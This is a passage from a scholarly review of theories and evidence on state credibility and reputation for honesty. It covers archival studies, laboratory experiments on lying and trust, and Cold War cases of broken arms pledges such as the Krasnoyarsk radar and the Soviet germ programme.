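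The historian Chen Jian argues in *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994) that Chinese leaders began preparing for war in the summer, and that they wanted revolutionary prestige abroad and political mobilization at home as well as a secure border. He thinks they would probably have fought even if the Americans had stopped at the parallel. If so, believing Zhou would not have kept China out of the war, and his message was also misleading because it implied that the Americans could avoid a war with China by staying south.

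A telegram from the Soviet ambassador in Beijing on 3 October complicates both views. It relayed a message from Mao to Stalin that China would not send troops for the time being. Mao overcame his colleagues' doubts in the following days and gave the order on 8 October. Zhou seems to have threatened war before his government had decided whether to fight. In Sartori's game a threat is either sincere or a bluff from the start, but Zhou's warning may have been neither when he gave it, and it became true partly because the Americans ignored it.

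### Russia before 1914 and India in 1962

Sartori also looks at Russia between 1908 and 1914, where German disbelief has a similar history. Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in October 1908, and Russia backed Serbia's protests until Germany demanded in March 1909 that it accept the annexation. Russia gave way, and during the Balkan Wars of 1912–1913 it again pressed Serbia to yield to Austria. Germany may have dismissed later Russian warnings because of these retreats, but they did not necessarily show that Russia had lied. Russia had not clearly promised to fight in 1909, and had advised Serbia to drop its territorial claims before the German demand arrived. Jagow's letter of July 1914 supports a simpler explanation. He expected only bluster from St. Petersburg because he thought Russia was not yet ready for war, though he thought it would be in a few years.

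Her 1962 case comes closer to a tested threat. India had begun placing small military posts in territory that China also claimed, assuming that China would protest but not attack. In July, amid stern warnings from Beijing, Chinese troops surrounded an Indian post in the Galwan valley but did not attack it. The Indian government took this as proof that its policy was working and set up more posts. China attacked along the border on 20 October. The sequence fits both Sartori's theory and a theory of resolve, since India could have concluded either that Chinese warnings were false or that China was unwilling to fight. India's lack of faith in China's word is also odd, because twelve years earlier India had carried Zhou's warning to the Americans and seen it come true. Either the more recent Galwan episode outweighed Korea, as Sartori's model allows, or Indian leaders did not think they could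 infer much about a quarrel over mountain posts from a war against the Americans.

### Credibility from power and interests

Daryl Press argues that past behaviour has little to do with credibility. His doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?* (2001), compares two hypotheses. Under the reputation hypothesis, leaders predict an adversary's actions from its earlier ones. Under the rival hypothesis, they ask whether the adversary has the power to carry out its threat now, and whether the issue matters enough to it. Press searched American and British archives for both kinds of reasoning during the Berlin and Cuba crises of 1958 to 1962.

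The case tests honesty as well as resolve, because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev kept issuing ultimatums that he did not enforce. In November 1958 he gave the Western allies six months to leave West Berlin and threatened to hand control of their access routes to East Germany if they stayed. By May 1959 he had withdrawn the ultimatum. He issued another in June 1961 and let it lapse too. On Sartori's theory, this should have made the next Soviet threat less believable, but Press found that Soviet credibility grew over the period. He reports that American and British officials worried constantly about their own reputations but did not use past Soviet behaviour to judge Soviet threats.

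Press's general conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* is that if a country has the power to carry out its threats and an interest in doing so, "those threats will be believed even if the country ..." (quoted in Dartmouth 2014). This directly contradicts Sartori.

One possible answer is that officials can fear a threat without believing it. Suppose that keeping West Berlin is worth 1 to a government and a nuclear war would be a loss of 100. Even a 2 percent chance that the threat is genuine then makes giving way look better than standing firm, so alarm in Washington doesn't show that anybody thought war was likely. Soviet military power was also changing, which could have raised Soviet credibility by more than the empty threats lowered it. Press's evidence limits this answer, because officials who discounted Soviet threats after earlier ones proved empty should have mentioned the lapsed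 ultimatums as a reason for doubt.

The officials' concern for their own reputations matters to Sartori's argument even if Press is right about everything else. Her theory requires both that leaders expect others to remember their lies and that others do remember them. Press finds plenty of evidence for the first and hardly any for the second. Leaders who wrongly expect their lies to be remembered might still avoid bluffing, and they may never discover their mistake because they rarely see how a rival judges them. But the rival would gain nothing from this, since it would still judge their threats by their military strength.

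Press's theory gives restraint pledges even less weight. A government that judges words by power and interests will believe a promise not to build a weapon only if the speaker couldn't build it or has no use for it, no matter how many promises the speaker has kept.

Press's *The Credibility of Power* applies the same argument to the crises of the 1930s, when Britain and France repeatedly gave way to Germany. It finds that German leaders did not judge the two countries' credibility by their history of keeping commitments. The best-known evidence on the other side is Hitler's speech to his generals on 22 August 1939, in which he called his enemies little worms and said that he had seen them at Munich. But he also dwelt on how poorly armed Britain was and how little it could do for Poland, and it is hard to tell from the speech which argument persuaded him.

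Even taken at face value, the remark about Munich concerns resolve. Chamberlain had conceded the Sudetenland at the conference, and Hitler drew a conclusion about his courage. If an honest concession preserves the credibility of later threats, as it does in Sartori's model, Britain's guarantee to Poland in March 1939 should have benefited from it, but Hitler invaded Poland anyway.

### Whom leaders blame, and where the lessons apply

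In *Reputation and International Politics*, Mercer explains why observers might ignore a clear record. A reputation forms only when observers attribute conduct to character, since conduct they attribute to circumstances gives them no basis for predicting what a state will do next time. Mercer argues that people attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they welcome to circumstances. They decide that a rival that stands firm is aggressive by nature and that one that backs down had no choice. An adversary can therefore easily gain a reputation for resolve but will rarely lose one, and the reverse holds for an ally.

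Mercer was writing about resolve, but the same rule can be applied to honesty, and it treats threats and pledges differently.

| What a rival does | Does the observer welcome it? | Likely explanation | Effect on the rival's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens, then gives way | Yes | Circumstances | Little harm |
| Threatens, then fights | No | Character | Seems more resolute |
| Promises restraint and keeps the promise | Yes | Circumstances | Little credit |
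| Promises restraint and secretly breaks the promise | No, once it finds out | Character | Seems dishonest |

If the extension is right, Sartori's mechanism should be weakest for threats, where she applied it, because governments would forgive an enemy's empty ones. It should be stronger for pledges, where discovered cheating would do lasting damage. But a rival's years of compliance would earn it almost no trust, because observers would say it lacked the money or engineers to cheat.

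Hitler's remark about Munich does not fit Mercer's rule well, because Hitler welcomed the British concession but still attributed it to the character of the men who made it. The rule is also hard to apply when it is unclear whether an observer welcomed an action. An American official in 1959 might have been relieved that the Berlin deadline passed but furious that Khrushchev had set it, and the rule predicts a different explanation for each reaction.

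Ted Hopf's *Peripheral Visions* (1994) examines what Soviet leaders concluded from American successes and failures in the Third World between 1965 and 1990. Successive American governments had feared that losing Vietnam would invite challenges in Europe, but Hopf found that Soviet leaders rarely took an American defeat in a distant war as a sign that the United States would abandon its main allies.

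This evidence bears mainly on resolve and fits Sartori's later model, in which a reputation for resolve carries over poorly between unlike disputes. A reputation for honesty should carry over better, but Hopf's cases do not show whether it does. Most American failures in the Third World combined a lost war with a broken commitment, as when the United States did not act in 1975 on President Nixon's private promise to defend South Vietnam. Soviet leaders had no reason to separate the loss from the broken commitment.

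### What British officials inferred, 1855–1914

Press, Mercer and Hopf each studied a limited set of episodes. Trager's *Diplomacy* instead takes a quantitative approach, using the Confidential Print, a record of papers that the British Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet, its own officials and the monarch. Trager collected the conclusions that British officials drew between 1855 and July 1914 about the security-related behaviour and intentions of the other European great powers, and noted the basis for each. A second dataset contains the security-related demands, offers and assurances that other European powers made between 1900 and 1914.

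In Trager's data, British officials drew far more of their conclusions from diplomacy than from military factors such as weapons building or the balance of power. This is a problem for any theory in which words don't matter, and for a simple reading of Press. The officials' inferences were also similar in and out of crises, which weakens Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's point that studies of crises understate the effect of reputation, though the data cover a long period and only one country's officials.

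The officials may not have been checking anybody's record for honesty. Trager proposes four other ways a private message can be informative, all of which depend on a risk the speaker takes by sending it. In 1859 Austria rejected a compromise under which it and Piedmont would both pull back troops, and insisted that Piedmont move first. Austria thereby gave up a settlement it could probably have had, and the British ambassador in Vienna concluded that it would not accept less. He could conclude this without knowing whether Austria had told the truth before. One of Trager's models also predicts that threats from a weaker adversary convey more, since it risks more by making them, and the data support this.

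Trager's account of 1938 also gives reason to doubt that honest concessions are safe. He argues that when Britain first gave ground, German leaders inferred that it would give more, and they raised their demands. If he is right, admitting that an interest is minor leads a rival to ask for more, which does a state more harm than Sartori's calculation allows.

### The Berlin documents, counted by computer

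Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, re-examined Khrushchev's Berlin crisis using a much larger body of text. They digitized more than 18,000 declassified documents from 1958 to 1963 and compared the signals sent by Soviet public statements, private statements, and actions.

Katagiri and Min took private statements from State Department cables reporting conversations with Soviet officials, and public statements from an American service that translated foreign broadcasts and press releases. They took the assessments that these signals might have changed from White House papers. They split the documents into 300-word passages, marked a sample by hand for Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin, and trained a statistical model to mark the rest. Material actions came from *New York Times* reports. A draft of the article counts 91 hostile events, and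 in 81 of them the other side stopped or detained Western convoys and transports. They could then follow signals and assessments week by week.

Actions influenced the White House more than public or private statements did. The content of public statements varied more than that of private ones, which Katagiri and Min attribute to governments addressing several audiences at once. Private statements had a larger effect on American assessments than public ones. This contradicts the expectation that public words are more believable because leaders face consequences for breaking them. But in the draft, neither kind of statement had a substantively noteworthy effect compared with material actions.

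The findings partly support Acheson's complaint that China should have put more on the table in 1950. They fit less well with his reason for dismissing Zhou's message, which was that private messages are easy to disown. The difference may lie in the channel, since Kennedy and Khrushchev began writing to each other directly in the autumn of 1961, while China had to rely on an ambassador whom Truman distrusted.

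The officials Trager studied relied mostly on diplomacy, while the White House in 1958–1963 responded mostly to actions. But the two studies measure different things. Trager counted the reasons officials gave, whereas Katagiri and Min looked for changes in assessments that followed changes in signals. A government might form its basic view of a rival through years of conversation and still revise that view only in response to actions such as tank movements.

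Neither study isolates honesty. Katagiri and Min measured how willing the Soviet Union seemed to use force, and treated statements from 1958 and 1962 alike. Their data would allow a more direct test. If Sartori is right, Soviet statements should have influenced the White House less after the first ultimatum lapsed in May 1959, controlling for the change of president and the growth of Soviet power. If Press is right, the lapse should have made no difference.

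### What officials leave out

Documents show what officials wrote, and officials write for a purpose. In her review of Trager's book for *Roundtable XI-16* (2020), by Maddux, Hall and colleagues, Sartori notes that diplomats want to win arguments and make their own embassies look good. They also write in a hurry and may not know why they reached a conclusion. Foreign Office staff tend to report what they learn through diplomatic channels, because that is their job. This tendency weakens Trager's comparison of diplomacy with military factors, since a war ministry's files might produce the opposite ranking.

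Todd Hall adds in the same roundtable that a record of reasons omits the signals that nobody noticed. Prejudice or long familiarity can determine which messages an official takes seriously, and if everyone in the ministry shares the prejudice, nobody needs to write it down. A reputation for dishonesty could go unrecorded for the same reason.

This makes the absence of references to past lies in the Berlin papers weaker evidence against Sartori than it first appears, but not evidence for her. No archive could disprove a theory that both predicts such references and explains their absence. Her case would be stronger if documents showed officials changing their minds about a government's next statement after learning that an earlier one was false, especially if its power and interests had stayed the same. The American record of 1950 does not show this clearly, because China's quarrel over Taiwan,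 its apparent weakness and its lack of a direct channel to Washington were also reasons to disbelieve it.

*Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review of more recent books, describes progress toward a consensus that reputation matters in world politics, with research now turning to when observers are most likely to rely on it. A record of an official citing a rival's past lies would help answer that question. It would not prove that the lies changed the decision, because an official who has already decided to ignore a warning has good reason to look for an old bluff to cite.

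## What experiments show about lying, being caught and being believed again

The American documents of 1950 can't show whether Acheson would have believed China if it had never threatened Taiwan. Experimenters can compare what happens with and without a lie, though their subjects are usually students or paid survey respondents playing for a few dollars.

### Honesty when honesty would pay

*Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (Wilson and Vespa 2020) is the closest test of Sartori's argument. In each round, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, regardless of earlier rounds, and only the sender knows which it is. She tells the receiver "invest" or "don't". He invests fully, partly or not at all, and then learns whether the investment was good. Whatever its quality, she earns 1 if he invests fully, 1/3 if he invests partly and nothing if he stays out. He earns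 1 for investing fully in a good investment or staying out of a bad one, 2/3 for investing partly, and nothing for investing fully in a bad one.

If they met only once, she would say "invest" whatever she knew, and he would ignore her and invest partly. When they play repeatedly, he can punish a lie by ignoring her from then on. The discount factor was 3/4, so all later rounds together were worth three times the present one. Whether this threat deters her from lying depends on how he responds when she honestly reports bad news.

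If the receiver (he) stays out whenever the sender (she) says "don't", she earns 1/2 per round on average, compared with 1/3 if he ignores her. Lying about a bad investment gains her 1 today and loses her 1/6 in each later round. That loss is worth only 1/2 today, so she lies. If he instead invests partly when she says "don't", she earns 2/3 on average. A lie then gains her 2/3 today and loses her 1/3 in each later round, which is worth 1 today, so she tells the truth. He averages 5/6, which is more than the 2/3 he gets by ignoring her but less than he would get if she told the truth and he could stay out of bad investments entirely. Wilson and Vespa call the sender's share an information rent.

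Participants played 15 of these repeated games in sessions of 14 or 16 people. The *Online Appendix to Information Transmission Under the Shadow of the Future* (2019) gives detailed results for the last eight games, when the players had experience. Senders with a fixed partner reported a bad investment truthfully only 26 percent of the time. Their advice to invest was therefore right only 57 percent of the time, less than the two-thirds needed for full investment to pay off, and receivers who got that advice invested fully a quarter of the time. Over all 15 games, senders lied about bad investments 68 percent of the time to a fixed partner and 79 percent of the time when they had a new partner each round. That difference is not statistically significant.

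Senders in fixed pairs who told the truth about a bad investment in the first round recovered about four-fifths of what they had given up by not lying in later rounds. In total they earned about as much as the liars, so the incentive to be honest was weak.

When partners could chat, senders reported bad investments truthfully 80 percent of the time, and receivers invested fully in 86 percent of good investments, up from 28 percent without chat. In about three-quarters of the conversations, partners mentioned the arrangement in which the receiver invests partly after honest bad news, but few of them also mentioned a punishment for breaking it. Pairs that discussed the arrangement were about 50 percentage points more likely to invest fully in every good investment, though they may have understood the game better to begin with.

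In one version of Wilson and Vespa's experiment, the receiver also saw at the end of each round what the sender would have said had the investment been of the other kind, so he could recognize an honest sender at once. Truthful reports of bad investments rose only to 32 percent. The main difficulty was that the players had not settled how to share the gains from honesty. Receivers could already detect lies in the basic version, since they learned the truth after every round.

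Kuzmics (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. When an informed adviser and a decision-maker with conflicting interests deal with each other repeatedly, one equilibrium gives the decision-maker everything he could want, but it does not survive if the two can renegotiate. The efficient arrangements that do survive are compromises. The adviser may tell the truth while the decision-maker does not fully use it, or the adviser may exaggerate while the decision-maker pretends to believe him.

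Sartori's model contains no such compromise, because a defender that admits it will not fight loses the whole strip of land. The experiment suggests that defenders would admit this more often if the challenger then asked for less than it could take. That is a lot to expect of a rival. If Trager is right about 1938, German leaders took a British concession as a reason to ask for more.

Like the value of the land in her game, the state of the investment is new in every round, so a receiver who remembers past rounds learns about the sender's truthfulness but not about the next investment. However, the experiment has no third parties, so a sender who lies loses credibility with only one partner. A government caught bluffing loses it with everyone watching, which should make honesty easier to sustain between states than in the laboratory.

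### Talk in other games

People who meet only once are often more honest than theory predicts. Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, tested whether this happens only because most experiments restrict what people can say. When senders could write in ordinary language, they still exaggerated and still conveyed more information than the equilibrium predicts. Wilson and Vespa's players had more reason to be honest, so it is odd that they told so many lies. A possible explanation is that people in lasting relationships also bargain over who benefits, and senders who gain nothing from honesty soon stop being honest.

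Open communication does not always help people cooperate. A rival who can rely on a declaration can also exploit it. In *Communication, Commitment, and Deception in Social Dilemmas*, strangers made public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of communication did not increase cooperation, and cooperation fell when players could publicly commit themselves to an action.

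### Threats that nobody else hears

In Sartori's theory, a threat is believable because other states will hear about a bluff. *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter 2011) tested threats when others could not hear about a bluff. Sixteen students played defenders and another sixteen played challengers. Each defender faced eight challengers in turn, and each challenger could see whether the defender had fought or backed down before. A third of the defenders were strong and preferred to fight, while the rest were weak and preferred to give way. The students played five rounds without messages, then played with messages in which the defender told each challenger whether he would fight. Only that challenger saw the message.

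Threats deterred many of the first challengers, although they should have had no effect, since every defender gains by threatening. Defenders threatened 91 percent of the time. Without messages, 83 percent of the first challengers went ahead, compared with 38 percent after a threat. The effect faded by the third challenger, when there was usually a record of conduct to judge by. Being able to threaten also made weak defenders about 16 percentage points more likely to fight the first challenger, although nobody would have known if they had broken their word.

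Tingley and Walter think that some players used threats to show that they understood the game. In theory, weak defenders should fight early challengers to deter later ones, and early challengers should stay away. Talk moved both sides towards this behaviour, which makes the explanation plausible. They also consider that some players may dislike lying or want to be consistent, but their design cannot separate these explanations. Everybody played without messages first and with them second, so practice could account for part of the change. This is less likely because they report little sign of learning across the rounds without messages.

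The experiment shows that a costless threat can influence a stranger for a short time. It gives no evidence about a reputation for honesty, since later challengers could see that a defender had backed down but not that he had promised to fight. A follow-up that showed them the messages would test Sartori's idea. If a defender who admitted weakness and then backed down was more believable later than one who threatened to fight and then backed down, the difference would be due to honesty.

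Tingley and Walter describe an earlier experiment by Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2003) in which the same two people bargained repeatedly. Lies and threats won better terms at first, but liars suffered later because their victims punished them, even though the sums were small.

### How many people look ahead

Honest diplomacy needs governments that value later disputes, and a companion study, *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011), measured how far people do so. Princeton students played the deterrence game without messages and earned $18 to $30 in total for slightly under an hour. A weak defender earned 300 points if the challenger stayed away, 160 for giving way and 70 for fighting. A weak defender who fought the first challenger therefore gave up 90 points, but would gain 140 if this deterred a single later one.

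Defenders who faced eight challengers had more to gain from a reputation than those who faced four, but they were 24 percentage points less likely to fight the first one. Nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation, and several explained that they had picked whatever paid most in the current round. Some others kept fighting until almost the last challenger, long after fighting had stopped being worthwhile.

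Players who built reputations did benefit from them. Challengers were much more likely to go ahead against a defender who had backed down, and defenders who fought early earned more over the rest of the game. These were reputations for resolve, and because a defender's type never changed within a sequence, past conduct was a far better guide than it is in Sartori's model. Many players did not adjust their conduct to the number of encounters still to come. This matters for her theory because in her equations a longer future raises R and so makes states more honest.

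### Trust after a lie

Sartori's model restores a bluffer's credibility after two periods, and McGillivray and Smith's never does. *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) studied recovery in a laboratory and found that people who had been let down came to trust again after they saw a consistent series of trustworthy actions. When the same untrustworthy actions came with deception, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and the same series of trustworthy actions.

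An article in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's journal, illustrates the difference between forgetting and lying with a friend who borrows a rented film and forgets to return it. You might lend him another, but you would be less inclined to if he had told you he had returned it and you then saw the disc on top of his television.

The result sits between the two models, since trust partly returned. The effect on R depends on how long the remaining distrust lasts. If a state loses x in each period it is ignored and δ is 0.9, being ignored for the next two periods is a loss worth 1.71x today. Losing only 19 percent of x in every future period is an equal loss. Listeners who go back to dealing with a liar but always discount his word slightly can therefore deter lying as well as listeners who ignore him completely for two periods and then trust him fully again. However, "never" here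 means only that trust had not fully returned by the end of the study.

The distinction between bad conduct and deception is more useful for restraint pledges than for threats. A government that announces it is leaving an agreement disappoints its partners without misleading them, while one that builds the banned weapon and keeps repeating its promise also deceives them. If governments react as the participants did, secret cheating should do lasting damage and open withdrawal should not, so a state that wants to stop complying has a reason to say so. Trust should also be harder to repair after secret cheating. Schweitzer and colleagues found that a promise to change speeds up recovery, but less so after a lie, and a new pledge is usually what a government caught cheating has to offer.

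*Predictable and predictive emotions*, by contrast, starts from the observation that people known to have broken trust often persuade others to trust them again with promises and apologies, even when the players are anonymous and unrelated. The paper reports on trust games with messages, in which one player decides whether to rely on another who can betray that reliance. The emotions that followed a betrayal predicted who apologized and who trusted again. This is compatible with Schweitzer and colleagues' result, because people may resume dealing with someone they trust less than before.

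### Listeners who misjudge the record

Listeners also have to judge whether a false statement was a lie. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, an experiment on forecasters who care about their reputations, many forecasters told the truth even when a different report would have served them better. Evaluators had trouble working out the forecasters' strategies and treated accurate forecasts as honest ones. This mistake improved communication because it gave forecasters less reason to distort what they knew.

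The same mistake would do more harm in arms control, where sincere promises can fail through bad luck. It would also make a government look honest if it lied about its intentions and then failed to build the weapon.

Reports from third parties can be wrong too. Fonseca and Peters (2017) let players pass on gossip about how others had behaved in a trust game. Some of the gossip was false, largely because players wanted to punish untrustworthy ones, but this did not reduce trust. When the researchers made the gossip highly inaccurate, trust fell, but it was still higher than when players could not communicate. These results fit the condition for honesty when accusations can be false, g ≤ (d − f) × R. They also suggest that exaggerated accusations do less harm when they fall mainly on the guilty.

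### The country, the leader and the issue

In survey experiments, researchers describe a dispute to respondents and vary the details at random. Renshon and colleagues ran one in August 2014 with 1,804 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. On average, respondents put the chance that country A would stand firm at 80 percent if they had read that it stood firm in earlier crises, and at 35 percent if they had read that it backed down.

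The gap was the same whether A was stronger than its opponent, weaker or equal. This goes against Press's view that observers look only at present power and interests. But the respondents knew little about country A apart from its record, and officials in a real crisis know much more. The scenario about the United States and Iran was a harder test, and a record of standing firm still raised the estimate from 32 to 66 percent.

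In the abstract scenario, having the same leader in both crises added 16 points to the effect of the record when she had little influence over foreign policy, and 24 when she had complete control. In the Iranian scenario, it added only 5 and 11 points respectively. If honesty works like resolve, a new leader would repair even less of a country's credibility in the realistic Iranian scenario than in the abstract one, which further weakens Guisinger and Smith's argument.

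The earlier disputes were with the same opponent, so the answers show only that a reputation persists within one rivalry. They don't show whether it carries over to a different rival, or from a border dispute to an arms agreement. A simple extension would be to randomly vary whether a government had broken its word over trade or over weapons, and then ask about a weapons pledge.

People also disagree about which reputations are worth having. American hawks worry that their country will look inconsistent, while doves worry just as much that it will look belligerent, according to the survey experiments and automated text analysis in *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018). Backing down from a threat should therefore trouble mainly hawks, but secretly breaking a promise not to build a weapon could trouble both groups if they found out.

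### From students to governments

Tingley and Walter warn that students in a laboratory may behave differently from leaders, but think the variety they found among students probably exists among leaders too. They also point out that Princeton students, like leaders, have come through a highly competitive selection. Renshon and colleagues argue that their results probably understate the effects among officials, who are better informed and more practised at this kind of reasoning. They cite several comparisons that found little difference between elites and the public. Their references include an experiment in the Knesset, the Israeli parliament, though it too dealt with resolve.

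This reassurance is weaker for honesty. Ordinary people tell the truth in one-off games partly because they dislike lying, and a diplomat who would never cheat a colleague may feel obliged to deceive a rival on the country's behalf. Laboratory rates of honesty among strangers could therefore overstate how honest governments are. But foreign ministries have years to negotiate the kind of bargain that Wilson and Vespa's players reached in a few messages, and their staff are paid to think about the next dispute.

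These experiments differ most from a restraint pledge in what listeners find out. Wilson and Vespa's receivers learned the truth after every round, and the bargain their players reached depends on that. If a receiver learned of a lie one round later and kept trusting the sender in the meantime, the sender would gain 2/3 from the first lie and 1/3 on average in the extra round, worth 0.92 in total today. The punishment would also start a round later and reduce her payoff by only 0.75 in today's terms, so she would do better to lie, even in pairs that had agreed on how to share the gains.

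## Arms restraint pledges that were broken and found out

Governments that relied on arms pledges have sometimes waited more than ten years to learn whether the other side was keeping its word, and the states that broke their pledges usually went on denying it.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Each government had announced that it would hold off as long as the others did, but there was no treaty and there were no inspections. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, promising only to give notice first. Khrushchev had made a stronger promise, that the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did.

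On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb two days later and more than fifty by early November, including the most powerful ever detonated. It blamed the Berlin crisis and the tests that France, an American ally, had begun in 1960. The French tests allowed Moscow to claim that the condition attached to its promise no longer held.

The Soviet government hid its preparations to resume testing. Western governments did not have to uncover the breach itself, because the Soviet government announced it beforehand and they could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away. On 10 July Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that tests would resume, and he dismissed a written objection from the physicist Andrei Sakharov. His diplomats went on talking in Geneva for seven more weeks.

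The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks and atmospheric tests the following April. In March 1962 President Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had prepared its tests in secret, and said the United States would never again offer an uninspected moratorium. He gave Moscow no credit for leaving the moratorium openly, though Schweitzer and colleagues' results might suggest it would get some. He treated an open exit after hidden preparations as a kind of deceit.

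Even so, the two countries signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left out underground tests, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes without inspections. The Americans accepted Soviet pledges where they could check them from outside the country. They had asked for inspections before the Soviets broke the moratorium in 1961, so the breach only strengthened a view they already held.

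In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused and gave the 1961 breach as one of its reasons. It also had warheads it wanted to test, so the breach may have served more to justify the refusal than to cause it. Gorbachev kept his moratorium for a year and a half anyway.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither country could expect to survive a nuclear war it started. It allowed both to build large early-warning radars only along their borders and facing outward, because a radar in the interior could also help guide interceptors. In about 1979 the Soviet Union began building one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of miles from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. An American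 spy satellite first detected it in July 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

Soviet officials said that the radar was for tracking objects in space. According to two former Soviet experts cited in Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), the Soviet Union had actually chosen the site to save money. The treaty allowed a site in the far north, which had brutal weather and no infrastructure. The defence minister and the General Staff preferred the cheaper location and did not foresee the political trouble it would cause.

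At least some Soviet officials knew that the American complaint was right. In an internal note of December 1986, published by the National Security Archive, the Central Committee staff member Vitaly Katayev conceded that the antenna's direction contradicted the treaty. The Soviet Union did not change its public position. In a paper reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, Soviet officials responded with a complaint about a new American radar at Thule in Greenland.

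The Soviets also looked for a way to give up the radar without confessing. They transferred it to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that in July 1988 they offered to take it down if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. An ambassador quoted in the paper's *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission and the Soviets determined not to make one.

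In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, finally told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that his country would dismantle the station. On 23 October he admitted to the Soviet parliament that the station violated the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), he implied that the military had misled the civilian leadership. Katayev's note shows that the leadership's staff had known of the violation for nearly three years.

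The American government struggled to decide how to respond to a breach that hardly anyone in Washington disputed. In July 1988 Colin Powell, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, told President Reagan that his advisers were split over whether to declare the Soviet radar a "material breach", which would have let the United States suspend parts of the treaty. No agency wanted to suspend anything. Opponents argued that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak. Supporters replied that if this administration could not declare so clear a violation a material breach, later ones would have little hope of acting on less clear cases. Iklé had predicted that governments would have this kind of difficulty after detecting a violation. Both options Powell sent to Reagan included refusing to sign new treaties on strategic weapons or space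 defences until Moscow resolved the violation.

Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons, and removing the radar cleared an obstacle to the START agreement of 1991. When Shevardnadze confessed, The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed that the violation had also helped Reagan argue for the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for missile defence. The confession removed that argument. Reagan had announced the plan in March 1983, four months before the satellite found the radar, so the violation cannot have prompted it.

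American officials welcomed the confession. One told the Los Angeles Times that more candor from Moscow about such issues would create more confidence. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1989) expressed surprise that people had largely just accepted the news that Moscow had lied for six years.

### The secret germ programme

When Shevardnadze admitted the radar violation, his government was still hiding a much larger one. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans developing and producing biological weapons but provides for no inspections. According to Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), the Soviet Union began building up a huge weapons research organization called Biopreparat in the mid-1970s and passed it off as civilian.

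The first evidence to reach the West came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk and at least 68 people died. Wampler and Blanton (2001) recount in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* that a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a brief report that October. American analysts then went back to satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound. When the Carter administration raised the matter in early 1980, Soviet officials replied that the victims had eaten tainted meat.

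The American charge was correct, but it did not convince everyone. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine its evidence. He doubted the second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. Even proof of a leak would not have established a violation, because the convention allows defensive research. Investigators including Meselson found the Reagan administration's "yellow rain" accusations unsubstantiated, which probably made him more sceptical of the same agencies' claims about anthrax. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

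Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's four main institutes (CISSM 2019), confirmed the existence of the Soviet biological weapons programme after he defected to Britain in October 1989. The Soviet leadership knew what he could reveal. According to papers that Hoffman obtained, the Foreign Ministry suggested in January 1990 telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all earlier Soviet statements that the country had never had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the proposal.

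Yazov's objection points to an effect of reputation that Sartori's model leaves out. A government that values its reputation for honesty has a reason not to start lying, but once it has lied, admitting the truth also exposes the earlier lies. If it thinks it can still keep them from being proved, it may go on lying to protect that reputation.

In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors protested privately in Moscow about suspected Soviet biological weapons. Baker gave Shevardnadze a paper on the allegations during a drive to a monastery, and Shevardnadze said that he did not think they could be true but would check. His prepared remarks for Baker on 1 August included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs he hinted that Baker might have had doubts about his honesty. Western experts visited several sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than they had arrived.

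Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation to President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 and publicly in May. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and he said the KGB had privately admitted that the military was responsible. *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in '79* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) reported that when Yeltsin was asked why he had kept quiet, he said nobody had asked him. Meselson was then able to take a team to Sverdlovsk. The team mapped where the victims had been and showed that nearly all of them were in a narrow strip downwind of the compound, and Meselson changed his mind.

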